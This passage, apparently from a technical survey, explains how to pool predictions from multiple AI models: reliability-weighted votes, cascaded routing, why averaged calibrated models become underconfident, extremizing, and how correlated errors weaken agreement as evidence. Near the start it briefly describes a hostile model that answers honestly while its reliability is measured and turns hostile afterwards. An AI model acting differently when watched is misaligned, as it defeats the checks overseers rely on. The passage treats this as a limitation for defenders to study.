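A model that is right less than half the time on yes-or-no questions gets a negative weight. For example, a reliability of 20% gives a weight of −1.39, so its "yes" counts the same as a "no" from a model that is right 80% of the time. In the researchers' tests, models that persistently argued for wrong answers had an estimated reliability of 18% to 24%, so the pool could use their answers as evidence for the opposite conclusion. A plain vote can't do this, and its accuracy fell towards chance.

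This protection depends on the bad behaviour appearing in answers to the labelled questions. A model that answers honestly while the researchers measure its reliability and becomes hostile later will keep its positive weight until they measure it again. The method also fails to identify the hostile model when different models are hostile at different times.

*A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) estimates each model's reliability from the pattern of answers across models, without using any labels. Using each model's probabilities for all the answers, instead of only its top answer, raised accuracy by 8.4 points over a plain vote. Weighting the models by their estimated reliability added another 5.5 points, bringing accuracy to 76.9%, 2 points above the best single model. However, the pooled probabilities were far too high.

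### Routing from a cheap model to a stronger one

Running every model on every question takes a lot of compute. *Routing* starts with a model that uses less compute and calls a stronger one only when the first answer seems doubtful. This is like referring cases to a person, except that the second answer also comes from a model with its own confidence and errors.

Miscalibration matters most when a system chooses between two models by comparing their confidence. Suppose that on some type of question, the small model has an average confidence of 0.90 but is right 60% of the time, while the large model has an average confidence of 0.85 and is right 85% of the time. The small model looks better by 0.05, so the system keeps its answers, even though the large model's accuracy is higher by 0.25. Rescaling the small model's confidence can change how its answers compare with another model's, even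 though it doesn't change how they rank against each other.

Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, built a router on this comparison:

1. Calibrate both models on labelled validation data.
2. Sort the validation questions into bins by the small model's confidence.
3. In each bin, subtract the small model's average confidence from the large model's.
4. Keep the small model's answers in the bins where the large model's advantage is smallest, and use the large model in the others.

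Routing between Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters worked better with calibrated confidence than with uncalibrated confidence on all five sets of language and programming questions. On MMLU, calibration reduced the small model's expected calibration error only from 0.18 to 0.09, but routing still improved. On ImageNet, calibration made almost no difference because the small image classifier was already well calibrated.

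The researchers had labels, so they could also have measured each model's accuracy in each bin directly. Their results show that calibrated confidence is a good signal for routing, but not that a router needs it when labelled data are available. *Wisdom of Committees* runs one image classifier, then adds others while the confidence of their averaged prediction is below a threshold. It chooses the thresholds directly, by trying many values on held-out images. One such system matched the accuracy of a large network with 5.4 times less computation, without calibrating any of the models.

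Kotte (2026), in *UCCI*, makes a stronger claim for calibration. The task was to extract details such as the camera and lens from 75,000 photo searches, using models with 4 and 12 billion parameters. At each step, the router measures the gap in probability between the small model's two most likely tokens, then averages these gaps. Isotonic regression converts the average into a probability that the small model is wrong, and the search goes to the large model if that probability is above a threshold. Calibration reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.12 to 0.03. Kotte reports a 31% lower cost at an accuracy score of 0.91, compared with 0.93 for the large model alone.

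Calibration can't explain the saving, however, because the router could have sent the same searches to the large model using a threshold on the original score, also chosen on labelled data. The router's advantage over rival methods must come from its choice of score or from how each method set its threshold.

The saving also looks too large. When a search goes to the large model, Kotte's cost formula includes only that model's cost, although the small model has to run first to produce the score. The reported costs imply that about 53% of searches went to the large model. Adding the small model's cost for those searches cuts the saving from 31% to about 13%.

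Kotte proves that a threshold on the calibrated probability of error is the cheapest policy based on that score, if the large model is equally accurate on whatever it receives. This assumption nearly held in the experiment, where the large model scored 0.928 on the searches it received and 0.932 on all of them. But questions that are hard for a small model are often hard for a large one too. *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (2025) points out that a router using only the small model's confidence can waste money on questions that both models get wrong. It also found that an old Llama model's confidence was close to chance on most of a difficult science test. This was appropriate given the model's accuracy, but it gave the router little basis for choosing between questions.

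A developer can try to fix this by training the small model instead of rescaling its confidence. In *I Know What I Don't Know*, Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models to be confident on tasks they got right and to pass the others to a larger model. This substantially improved routing for images, text and combinations of the two, because training can change which answers get low confidence.

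Distribution shift also weakens routers. Hao and colleagues measured how much of the accuracy gap between two image classifiers their router recovered, averaged over all possible budgets. Random routing scores 0.5. Their router scored 0.80 on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but 0.64 with heavy noise, 0.60 with heavy motion blur and 0.54 with heavy fog. In heavy fog, the small model's confidence predicted which images needed the stronger model barely better than chance.

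## Is an average of calibrated models itself calibrated?

An average of calibrated models is usually not calibrated. Suppose two models sort images into two equally common classes, and their errors are independent within each class. Each model gives every answer a confidence of 0.80 and is right 80% of the time, so both are calibrated. Both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of images and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they agree on 68%. When they agree, the average of their probabilities is still 0.80, but their shared answer is right in 64 of every 68 cases, or 94%.

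When the two models disagree, their average correctly gives each class 0.5, so all of the miscalibration comes from the images on which they agree. The table adds a third model of the same kind and shows the effect of replacing each average with the true probability. Ties are broken at random.

| | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 80% | 0.80 | 0 | 0.160 |
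| Average of two | 80% | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.131 |
| Average of two, corrected | 80% | 0.80 | 0 | 0.118 |
| Average of three | 90% | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.122 |
| Average of three, corrected | 90% | 0.90 | 0 | 0.085 |

The third model raises accuracy to 90% but leaves average confidence at 0.70, so the underconfidence doubles. The averages still have better Brier scores than a single model, so averaging improves the forecast here despite the underconfidence.

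### The general result

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that any weighted average of two or more distinct, calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated, as long as at least two of them have nonzero weight. The average also lacks *sharpness*, meaning that its probabilities are too cautious. The forecasts must be distinct because averaging two identical models gives the same model again.

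An identity from Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, shows why, and how large the effect is. They work with two classes and define a score called the *deviation from calibration*, or DC. If p is the probability a model gives to class 1, and y is 1 when class 1 is correct and 0 otherwise, then:

DC = average of (y − p)² − average of p(1 − p)

The first term is the model's Brier score, and the second is the Brier score we would expect if the model's probabilities were right. DC is positive for an overconfident model, which does worse than its probabilities imply, and negative for an underconfident model, which does better. A calibrated model has a DC of 0.

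Because y is always 0 or 1, y² equals y, and the expression inside the averages simplifies to:

y − p − 2yp + 2p²

Every term except the last is linear in p. If we average several models' probabilities, the linear terms simply average too. But the square of an average is smaller than the average of the squares whenever the models differ. Collecting that difference gives the identity, where w is the weight of each model and the weights sum to 1:

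DC of the average = weighted average of the members' DC − Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼ × average of (pᵢ − pⱼ)²

The last term measures disagreement among the members. It is never negative, so averaging can only lower DC, towards underconfidence. DC falls further when the members disagree more.

In the example with two models, there are 32% of images on which one model gives class 1 a probability of 0.8 and the other gives it 0.2. With equal weights, the disagreement term is ½ × 0.32 × 0.6² = 0.058. Both members have a DC of 0, so the average has a DC of −0.058, which means it is underconfident. The disagreement improves the Brier score from 0.160 to 0.131, and it raises the score implied by the average's own probabilities from 0.160 to 0.189. Each change accounts for half of the drop in DC.

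This proves the theorem for two classes. If every member is calibrated and at least two of them differ, the average has a negative DC, which a calibrated forecast cannot have, so the average is not calibrated.

The argument needs only the ordinary definition of calibration. Rahaman and Thiery describe a well-calibrated model more strictly, as one that gives the true probability for every input, and two different models can't both do that. DC is a single number for the whole dataset, so a model that is overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others can have a DC of 0 without being calibrated.

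### When averaging improves calibration

Many researchers have found that averaging improves calibration, and the identity explains that too. If the members are overconfident, their DC is positive, and disagreement brings it down towards 0.

The average of two overconfident models can be calibrated. Suppose the two models from the example are still right 80% of the time but now give every answer a confidence of 0.94. When they agree, the average is 0.94, and their shared answer is right 94% of the time. When they disagree, the average is 0.5, and each answer is right half the time.

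Rahaman and Thiery tested both situations with networks trained on all of CIFAR-100. The Brier scores here sum over all classes, so they aren't comparable with those above.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual networks | 70.8% | 0.098 | 0.411 |
| Their average | 78.4% | 0.059 | 0.308 |
| Individual networks after temperature scaling | 70.8% | 0.021 | 0.396 |
| Average of the scaled networks | 78.4% | 0.132 | 0.331 |
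| Average of the original networks, then temperature scaling | 78.4% | 0.034 | 0.303 |

The original networks were overconfident, so averaging them reduced their expected calibration error (ECE). Experiments usually average uncalibrated networks like these, and Rahaman and Thiery think this is why people believe ensembles are naturally well calibrated. After the individual networks were calibrated with temperature scaling, averaging them raised ECE from 0.021 to 0.132, which is higher than the ECE of a single uncalibrated network.

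Averaging also worsens calibration when training has already made the networks underconfident, as mixup (training on blended images) often does. Rahaman and Thiery trained 30 networks with mixup on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The individual networks had a mean ECE of 0.070, and their averaged predictions had an ECE of 0.139.

Most of the increase in ECE came from adding the first few networks. In a related experiment with the same amount of data, ECE was 0.073 for one network, 0.124 for four, 0.134 for eight and 0.139 for fifteen. The Brier score improved at each step, so a developer who watched only accuracy and the Brier score would not have noticed that calibration was getting worse.

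The problem can also occur with a full training set and with versions of a single network. MC-dropout creates many versions of one network by switching off random parts of it on each run. With mixup and the full CIFAR-100 training set, twenty such versions had an average ECE of 0.0492, while their ensemble's ECE was 0.0905.

### Why a more accurate ensemble can't keep its members' calibration

Wu and Gales (2021) reached a similar conclusion in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, using a different argument that works for any number of classes. The argument uses the weakest requirement for calibration, that average confidence over the whole dataset equals accuracy.

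An ensemble's confidence is the average probability that its members give to the ensemble's chosen label. No member gives that label more probability than it gives its own top label, so the ensemble's average confidence can't exceed the average confidence of its members. If confidence matches accuracy for both the members and the ensemble, the ensemble can't be more accurate than its members are on average.

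People build ensembles because they are more accurate than their members. So if the members are calibrated and the ensemble is more accurate than they are, it has to be underconfident. For the three models in the first table, accuracy rises to 90%, but average confidence can't go above 0.80 and falls to 0.70.

Averaging preserves one kind of calibration, the match between the average probability given to a class and how often that class occurs. If every member gives "cat" an average probability of 0.3, and 30% of the images are cats, the ensemble's average probability for "cat" will also be 0.3. The calibration errors appear in the confidence of the chosen answers.

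Wu and Gales trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-100 and plotted reliability diagrams for three. In all three, the ensemble's curve lay above the diagonal after they calibrated the members, which indicates underconfidence. The best temperature for the ensemble was also consistently lower than the best temperature for its members.

### Which should come first, pooling or recalibration?

Rahaman and Thiery's remedy is to average first and recalibrate afterwards, which they call *pool-then-calibrate*:

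1. Train the networks separately.
2. Average their probabilities.
3. Fit one temperature to the averages, using labelled data that none of the networks trained on.
4. Apply that temperature to every new average.

The temperature in the experiments was always below 1, so it sharpened the pooled probabilities. In the first example, a temperature of 0.5 would turn 0.80 into 0.94 and leave 0.5 unchanged, which is exactly the right correction. Like any temperature scaling, it does not change the predicted answers.

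For the 30 networks trained on 1,000 images, pool-then-calibrate cut the ensemble's ECE from 0.139 to 0.033. Rahaman and Thiery say, more modestly, that the method can halve ECE when data are scarce. Fitting the temperature took 50 of the 1,000 images away from training, and accuracy fell slightly, from 70.7% to 69.9%. With only 50 images for fitting, the ECE also varied a lot. Its standard deviation was 0.019, more than half its average.

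They then tested networks trained in this way on images with added noise. The average had an ECE of 0.151, compared with 0.066 for a single network, and pool-then-calibrate reduced it to 0.017. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one kind of noise and one small training set. Rahaman and Thiery also found that overconfidence increased as test images became less similar to the training images. A temperature below 1 raises confidence on every image, so it could correct the confidence on typical images while worsening overconfidence on the least familiar ones.

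#### One temperature for the ensemble

Scaling the members before averaging can also work, as long as the temperature is chosen to suit the ensemble. Rahaman and Thiery gave all the networks one shared temperature, chosen to make the average fit best. This worked about as well as pool-then-calibrate, and it left the individual networks slightly overconfident, like the two models at 0.94.

Lobacheva, Chirkova and colleagues (2020), in *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles*, found little difference in log loss between applying a temperature before averaging and applying it after, though scaling first was slightly better in most cases. This doesn't contradict the claim that the order matters, because both versions used a single temperature fitted to the whole ensemble. Neither calibrated each network separately, which is the method that fails. The results of both studies support fitting the temperature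 to the pool, and suggest that where it is applied matters much less.

Their results also show that an ensemble isn't always underconfident. The best temperature was sometimes above 1 and sometimes below, depending on the dataset and network type, and it rose with network size. Some ensembles of large networks were still overconfident after averaging, so a developer can't assume that the pooled probabilities need sharpening.

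Wu and Gales's comparison is consistent with this. For ensembles of LeNet, a small and very old design, ECE was 0.116 without scaling, 0.032 with a separate temperature for each member, and 0.022 with one temperature applied after averaging. The differences were much smaller for the three newer designs, and for one of them no method helped noticeably. They don't say explicitly whether they chose the separate temperatures to calibrate each member or the ensemble. The low ECE with separate temperatures suggests they chose them for the ensemble, since they had already shown that an ensemble of individually calibrated members was underconfident.

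They also tried using a different temperature for each of six ranges of pooled confidence. This lowered ECE further for two of the four designs, from about 0.018 to between 0.012 and 0.013. The example with three models shows why one temperature may not be enough. When all three agree, the average of 0.80 should be raised to 0.985, which requires multiplying its log-odds by 3. When they split two to one, the average of 0.60 should be raised to 0.80, which requires multiplying its log-odds by 3.4.

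#### Mixed results outside image classification

Mohammadzadeh, Prachaseree and Lejeune (2022) got less benefit from recalibration in *Investigating Deep Learning Model Calibration for Classification Problems in Mechanics*. They averaged ten networks for each of seven sets of simulated engineering problems, such as predicting whether a column would buckle left or right. Averaging alone lowered both the error rate and ECE on all seven. Adding temperature scaling, either before or after averaging, helped only sometimes.

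The worst result came from scaling first on a task where networks predicted which parts of a material would crack. Mohammadzadeh and colleagues suggest that class imbalance may be the cause, since only 2.9% of the pixels were cracked. The training method could also have contributed. For this task, they trained the networks to maximize the overlap between predicted and actual cracks, which doesn't reward accurate probabilities the way log loss does.

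These results are consistent with the identity, since averaging should help when the individual networks are overconfident, as deep networks often are. They also show that temperature scaling isn't guaranteed to improve an ensemble that averaging has already brought close to calibration. The researchers add that extra labelled data might be better used for training than for fitting a temperature.

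Fredsgaard and Schmidt ran the most direct comparison in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025). They built ensembles of four or eight networks for four tasks, then either fitted a temperature to each network separately or chose one shared temperature for the ensemble. The table shows the ensemble's ECE when they held out 5% of the data to fit the temperatures.

| Task | No scaling | Each network scaled separately | One temperature fitted to the ensemble |
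|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.005 |
| Chemical compounds | 0.028 | 0.048 | 0.039 |
| Type of forest cover | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Topic of news articles | 0.021 | 0.042 | 0.021 |

Separate scaling made the ensemble worse on three of the four tasks, as the theory predicts for members that become calibrated. A shared temperature was never worse than separate ones, but it clearly helped only with the photographs. Fredsgaard and Schmidt's detailed results don't support their claim that it also improved calibration for the news articles. When all the networks shared one held-out set, ECE rose from 0.019 to 0.028 at the smallest size, stayed the same or got slightly worse at most of the other sizes, and improved only at the largest, from 0.028 to 0.026.

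On the chemical compounds, even the shared temperature made ECE worse. This is probably partly due to a shortage of data, since 5% of that dataset is only about 160 compounds. But ECE also rose when they held out 20%, even though log loss improved slightly, from 0.449 to 0.443. They had chosen the temperature to minimize log loss, which doesn't guarantee a lower ECE.

#### Tuning the whole ensemble during training

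The same reasoning applies to decisions made before any recalibration. Developers normally choose settings such as weight decay, the penalty on large weights, by testing one network. But the log loss of an ensemble equals the average log loss of its members minus a term for their diversity. Testing one network measures only the first part, so it can't identify a setting that makes each network slightly worse but the ensemble better. Fredsgaard and Schmidt call the resulting drop in the ensemble's performance the *ensemble optimality gap*.

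On three of the four tasks, the best weight decay was lower for an ensemble than for a single network. This matches the example with two overconfident models, because less weight decay usually makes networks more overconfident. Tuning for the ensemble lowered its ECE on the photographs from 0.009 to 0.006 without a meaningful change in accuracy. On forest cover, it reduced errors but raised ECE from 0.001 to 0.004.

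*Early stopping* gave more consistent benefits. It halts training when performance on held-out data stops improving. When Fredsgaard and Schmidt monitored the ensemble's performance instead of each network's, training lasted longer. The individual networks generally became worse calibrated, but the ensemble made fewer errors and had a lower log loss. Its ECE improved on three tasks and stayed the same on the fourth. Temperature scaling then added no significant benefit.

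When the networks were trained without weight decay, averaging them removed much of the resulting miscalibration. ECE fell from an average of 0.058 for a single network to 0.018 for the ensemble on the photographs, and from 0.103 to 0.029 on the news articles. On the chemical compounds it fell only from 0.143 to 0.105, so averaging can leave a lot of overconfidence if the members don't disagree enough.

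These experiments all combined networks of the same design, which tend to have similar calibration errors. If the members are overconfident to different degrees, calibrating them first still helps prevent the most overconfident one from dominating. The pool then needs its own calibration.

### Why forecasters push averages towards 0 or 1

Statisticians who combine human forecasts face the same problem. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* gives the example of two political analysts, one in Russia and the other in the United States, who follow their local news. Each may make good use of what they know, but averaging their forecasts doesn't combine their different knowledge.

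If an event starts at even odds and two analysts each have separate evidence that makes it 80% likely, the average of their forecasts is 80%. Someone who knew both pieces of evidence would put the probability at 94%.

*Extremizing* corrects this by moving the average towards 0 or 1. A common way to do it is to multiply the log-odds by a number a greater than 1:

extremized probability = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

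With a = 2, an average of 0.80 becomes 0.94, 0.60 becomes 0.69, and 0.50 doesn't change. For a question with two possible answers, this is the same as temperature scaling with a temperature of 1/a, so extremizing an average of human forecasts is the same operation as applying pool-then-calibrate to an average of networks.

Ranjan and Gneiting's own remedy is slightly more flexible. Their *beta-transformed linear pool* takes a weighted average and passes it through the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, an S-shaped or bowed curve from 0 to 1 whose form depends on two parameters, α and β. If both are 1, the average stays as it was. If both are 3, the formula is:

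corrected probability = 10p³ − 15p⁴ + 6p⁵

This turns 0.80 into 0.942, very close to the 0.941 that the example requires. α, β and the weights must all be fitted to past forecasts whose outcomes are known. The method can also combine uncalibrated forecasts.

*Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) extends the transformation from yes-or-no events to forecasts of a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, where each forecaster assigns probabilities to a range of possible values. An average of such forecasts tends to be too spread out, and the transformation can narrow it. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) uses the transformation to combine two sources of forecasts about when a weather event will happen, but notes that plain averaging remains more common.

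Another option is to drop the highest and lowest forecasts before averaging the rest. *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* proposes this because averages become more underconfident as forecasters' opinions become more diverse. With the three models from the first table, trimming leaves only the middle forecast. When the models split two to one, that forecast is 0.80, which is correct, while the full average is 0.60. But when all three agree, trimming still gives 0.80, while the correct probability is 0.985. Rahaman and Thiery also tried trimming with their networks and found no consistent benefit over a plain average.

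### How far to push

The right amount of extremizing depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. For two analysts, a should be 2 if their evidence is entirely separate, and 1 if they read the same newspaper and reason in the same way, because their average is then already calibrated.

Wrongly assuming that two models are independent can hurt the Brier score more than correctly assuming it helps. In the example with two independent models, raising the combined confidence from 0.80 to 0.94 improves the Brier score from 0.131 to 0.118. If the two models are copies of each other, the same change worsens it from 0.160 to 0.180.

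The base rate also matters. In the earlier example of a disease that affects 10% of patients, two independent risk estimates of 20% should combine to 36%, but extremizing their average with a = 2 would lower it to 6%. The correction should push the average away from the base rate, which is the same as pushing it away from 50% only when the base rate is 50%. For rare and dangerous events, pushing away from 50% could hide cases that several models had flagged.

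The safest way to choose a is to check past forecasts. If a pool's forecasts of 0.70 came true 80% of the time, multiplying the log-odds by a ≈ 1.6 would correct them. The past forecasts should cover many unrelated events, since a hundred questions about one election may depend on a single outcome.

Past forecasts are especially important for ensembles of language models. Suppose a system asks a model for five forecasts of the same event and gets 0.80 each time. There are at least three possible explanations:

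- All five runs found the same news story, and forecasts like this come true 80% of the time. The average needs no correction.
- Each run found different evidence, so their agreement makes the event more likely than 80%. The average needs extremizing.
- The model is too cautious, and even its single forecasts of 0.80 come true 94% of the time. Extremizing would help, but so would recalibrating one forecast.

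The five numbers are identical in all three cases, so we can distinguish the cases only by their outcomes. A value of *a* that worked for a crowd of human forecasters may be much too high for repeated runs of one model.

Pooled probabilities from language models can also need the opposite correction. Those in *A Jury, Not an Electorate* were far too high, so correcting them would require a < 1, which pulls the pool back towards the middle. One value of a may not suit every kind of question. Michael and colleagues found that language models were overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones, so a correction fitted to easy questions could worsen a pool's confident errors on hard ones.

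## How much does agreement between models prove?

When two models give different answers to the same question, at least one of them is wrong. Disagreement can therefore expose a confident error before anyone has labelled the case.

Suppose a calibrated model gives an answer 95% confidence on a question with two possible answers, so the odds are 19 to 1 that it is right. A second model, which is right 80% of the time and errs independently, gives the other answer. This disagreement is four times as likely if the first model is wrong as if it is right, so the odds fall to 4.75 to 1, a probability of 83%. If a third model with the same accuracy, also erring independently, disagrees with the first, the probability falls to 54%, and someone should look at the case. But if the third model is a copy of the second, the probability stays at 83%.

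Disagreement reveals only the errors that models don't share. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time, and a person reviews every case on which they disagree. If the errors are independent, the reviewer checks 32% of cases and catches 80% of the first model's errors. If the errors have a correlation of 0.4 (where 0 means independent and 1 means the models always err together), the reviewer checks 19% of cases and catches only 48% of those errors. Someone who doesn't know that the errors are correlated might mistake the smaller number of disagreements for an improvement.

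### Deep ensembles

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed an easy way to produce several models that can disagree. A developer trains the same network several times, usually five, on the same data, with different random starting weights and a different data order each time. The ensemble's prediction is the average of the networks' probabilities. Giving each network a random resample of the data made results worse, probably because each then saw only about 63% of the distinct examples.

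The researchers measured disagreement by comparing each network's probabilities with the average:

disagreement = Σ KL(network's probabilities ‖ average probabilities)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Suppose four networks each give an image a 50% chance of being a cat. The average is 0.5 and the disagreement is 0. If two of them say 95% and two say 5%, the average is still 0.5, but the disagreement is 1.98. In the first case, the networks have all learned that such images are cats half the time. In the second, the training data didn't determine the answer, and the networks learned different ones. More training data would probably help in the second case but not in the first.

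To see how the method handles unfamiliar inputs, the researchers trained networks on handwritten digits and then tested them on letters. Larger ensembles spread their average probability over more digits, as they should for an image that isn't a digit. But the networks agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

The spread in the networks' predictions can't reveal a mistake they all learned from the same data. Five networks trained only on black dogs and lighter-colored cats would probably all call a white dog a cat.

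Repeated samples from one language model have even more in common, because they come from the same weights. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed sets of 50 answers to the same question. GPT-4.1, released in 2025, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on most of the graduate-level science questions. Those answers were right 52% of the time, compared with 48% for its most common answers across all the questions, so strong agreement was only weak evidence that an answer was right. Agreement was a better guide for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, whose high-agreement answers were right 64% of the time, compared with 52% overall.

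### What shared errors do to unanimity

Suppose three models answer questions with two possible answers, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right on 0.8³ = 51.2% of questions and all three are wrong on 0.2³ = 0.8%. Their unanimous answers are therefore right 98.5% of the time. If the models always err together, they agree on everything and are right 80% of the time.

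For a case in between, suppose that on 40% of questions all three models rely on the same source and give the same answer, which is right 80% of the time. On the other 60% they err independently. Then:

all right = 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.512 = 0.627

all wrong = 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.008 = 0.085

| Errors | All three agree | Right when all agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 52% | 98.5% |
| Shared source on 40% of questions | 71% | 88.1% |
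| Always together | 100% | 80% |

In the middle row, anyone who assumed independence would expect 1.5% of unanimous answers to be wrong, when the real figure is 11.9%.

Any two of these three models have errors with a correlation of 0.4. Even with that correlation and the models' accuracy fixed, their unanimous answers could be right anywhere from 85.4% to 98.9% of the time. The figure is 85.4% if, whenever two of the models err, the third does too, and 98.9% if no model ever errs alone. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves more generally that, for three or more models, pairwise correlations can't determine how often all of them are wrong at once.

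### How often do language models share errors?

Language models can share errors by failing on the same questions and by choosing the same wrong answer. When a question has more than two possible answers, models that fail on it may still disagree, which at least reveals an error.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The average was 60% for 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, where questions had four options and random choice among the wrong ones would give 33%. It was 42% for 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, where most questions had ten options and random choice would give 13%.

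Shared developers and architectures explained part of this. On the HuggingFace questions, sharing a developer was associated with 6.6 percentage points more agreement on wrong answers, and sharing a base architecture with 7.6 points more. But more accurate models also shared more wrong answers, even after the researchers accounted for developer and architecture.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, captured both forms of overlap in one measure, called CAPA:

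CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models would give the same answer if each picked one at random according to its own probabilities. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two independent models that give the right answer the same average probability as the real models do and spread the rest evenly over the wrong options. If two models each give the right answer an average probability of 0.8 on questions with four options, chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2²/3 = 0.653. If their observed agreement is 0.80, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653) = 0.42.

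Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both sets of questions they used. The trend was stronger in instruction-tuned models.

Some of the overlap in both studies may come from the questions. A plausible wrong option can lead models with nothing else in common to the same error, and neither chance baseline accounts for this. A mistake in the answer key would also make correct answers look like a shared error, especially among accurate models. Harder questions could also explain why overlap rises with accuracy, since strong models still get those wrong, but Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions. A unanimous wrong answer is equally dangerous whether it comes from a plausible option or from the models' shared origin. The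 cause matters when choosing a replacement model, because a model from a new developer may pick the same wrong option.

#### Nine judges

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured directly what unanimity was worth. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Each model was right 64% to 72% of the time, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.39. Kohli converted this into a number of independent votes:

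effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the mathematics behind this limit. If voters are equally accurate, the variance of the share of correct votes levels off above zero as the panel grows, unless the correlation between votes is zero. At a correlation of 0.39, even an unlimited number of judges is worth fewer than 2.6 independent votes.

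The nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9% of those, compared with 63.1% of the rest. If their errors were independent, the judges would almost never all pick the same wrong label. Their unanimous answers were instead about as accurate as the answers two independent judges agree on. Two such judges, each as accurate as these nine, would be right about 90% of the time when they agreed, if they chose evenly between the two wrong labels.

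"Right" here means matching the majority of 100 human annotators, who often disagreed, so some of the errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But even on items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes.

#### Questions that every model gets wrong

Chen tested a larger and newer pool of 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, all 67 models were wrong on 5.2% of problems, while a statistical model built from the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3%. The gap is consistent with the idea that pairwise correlations can miss failures common to the whole pool. However, the 5.2% is only 17 problems, so a few faulty answer keys or misread answers would change it a lot.

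#### Measures that exaggerate dependence

Some very high estimates of dependence between models partly reflect how researchers measured it. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports that five models carried only as much information as 1.6 independent ones. But this figure is based on how often the models gave the same answer, including when they were right, so five perfect models would count as a single vote.

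*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three language models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Some correlation is unavoidable, because when an event that everyone reasonably considered unlikely happens, all the forecasts are wrong in the same direction. The comparison with people is therefore more informative than the 0.77 alone, provided the human forecasts were of a similar kind.

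### Choosing models that fail differently

The obvious response is to build the ensemble from models that make different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that shows how much this can help. If two models have error rates e₁ and e₂ on a set of false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, then the share of the claims that both accept is:

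false agreement = e₁e₂ + ρ × √(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

If both models have a 20% error rate, the rate of false agreement is 4% plus 16% × ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces false agreement from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering both error rates to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. A more diverse partner that is also less accurate may therefore make the ensemble worse.

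Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in 15 open models from five families. They judged each claim with a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. With one type of probe, the error correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But their rates of false agreement were close, at 8.9% for different families and 9.8% for the same family. With another type of probe, false agreement was slightly higher across families. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% among individual pairs, so choosing models by family would miss most of the variation.

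Kohli's results are consistent with this. Judges from the same family had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for judges from different families, and the three most similar pairs each combined judges from different families. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel from 2.2 effective votes to 1.9, partly because it had two fewer judges.

Other evidence favours diversity. Chen found that an ensemble of different models beat repeated answers from one model when the quality was the same. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues that agreement among independently trained models can select correct solutions better than a model trained to grade each step of the reasoning. It treats low correlation between the models' errors as the decisive condition. These results are compatible with the others if developers choose an ensemble's models by their measured errors rather than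 by who made them.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) looks for a better predictor of shared errors than who developed the models. It tests, across 703 pairs of models, whether differences in how models produce their outputs predict fewer shared wrong answers, after accounting for accuracy and for differences in what the outputs mean. Because each model appears in 37 pairs, the data provide much less evidence than 703 independent pairs would.

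Even a well-chosen ensemble may not beat its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so they often outvoted the models that were right.

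### Measuring what agreement is worth

Labelled data can show how much to trust an ensemble's agreement without anyone having to model the dependence:

1. Run every member on labelled cases that none of them trained on.
2. Group the cases by how the votes split.
3. Measure how often the majority is right in each group.
4. Use that share as the pool's confidence in new cases with the same split.

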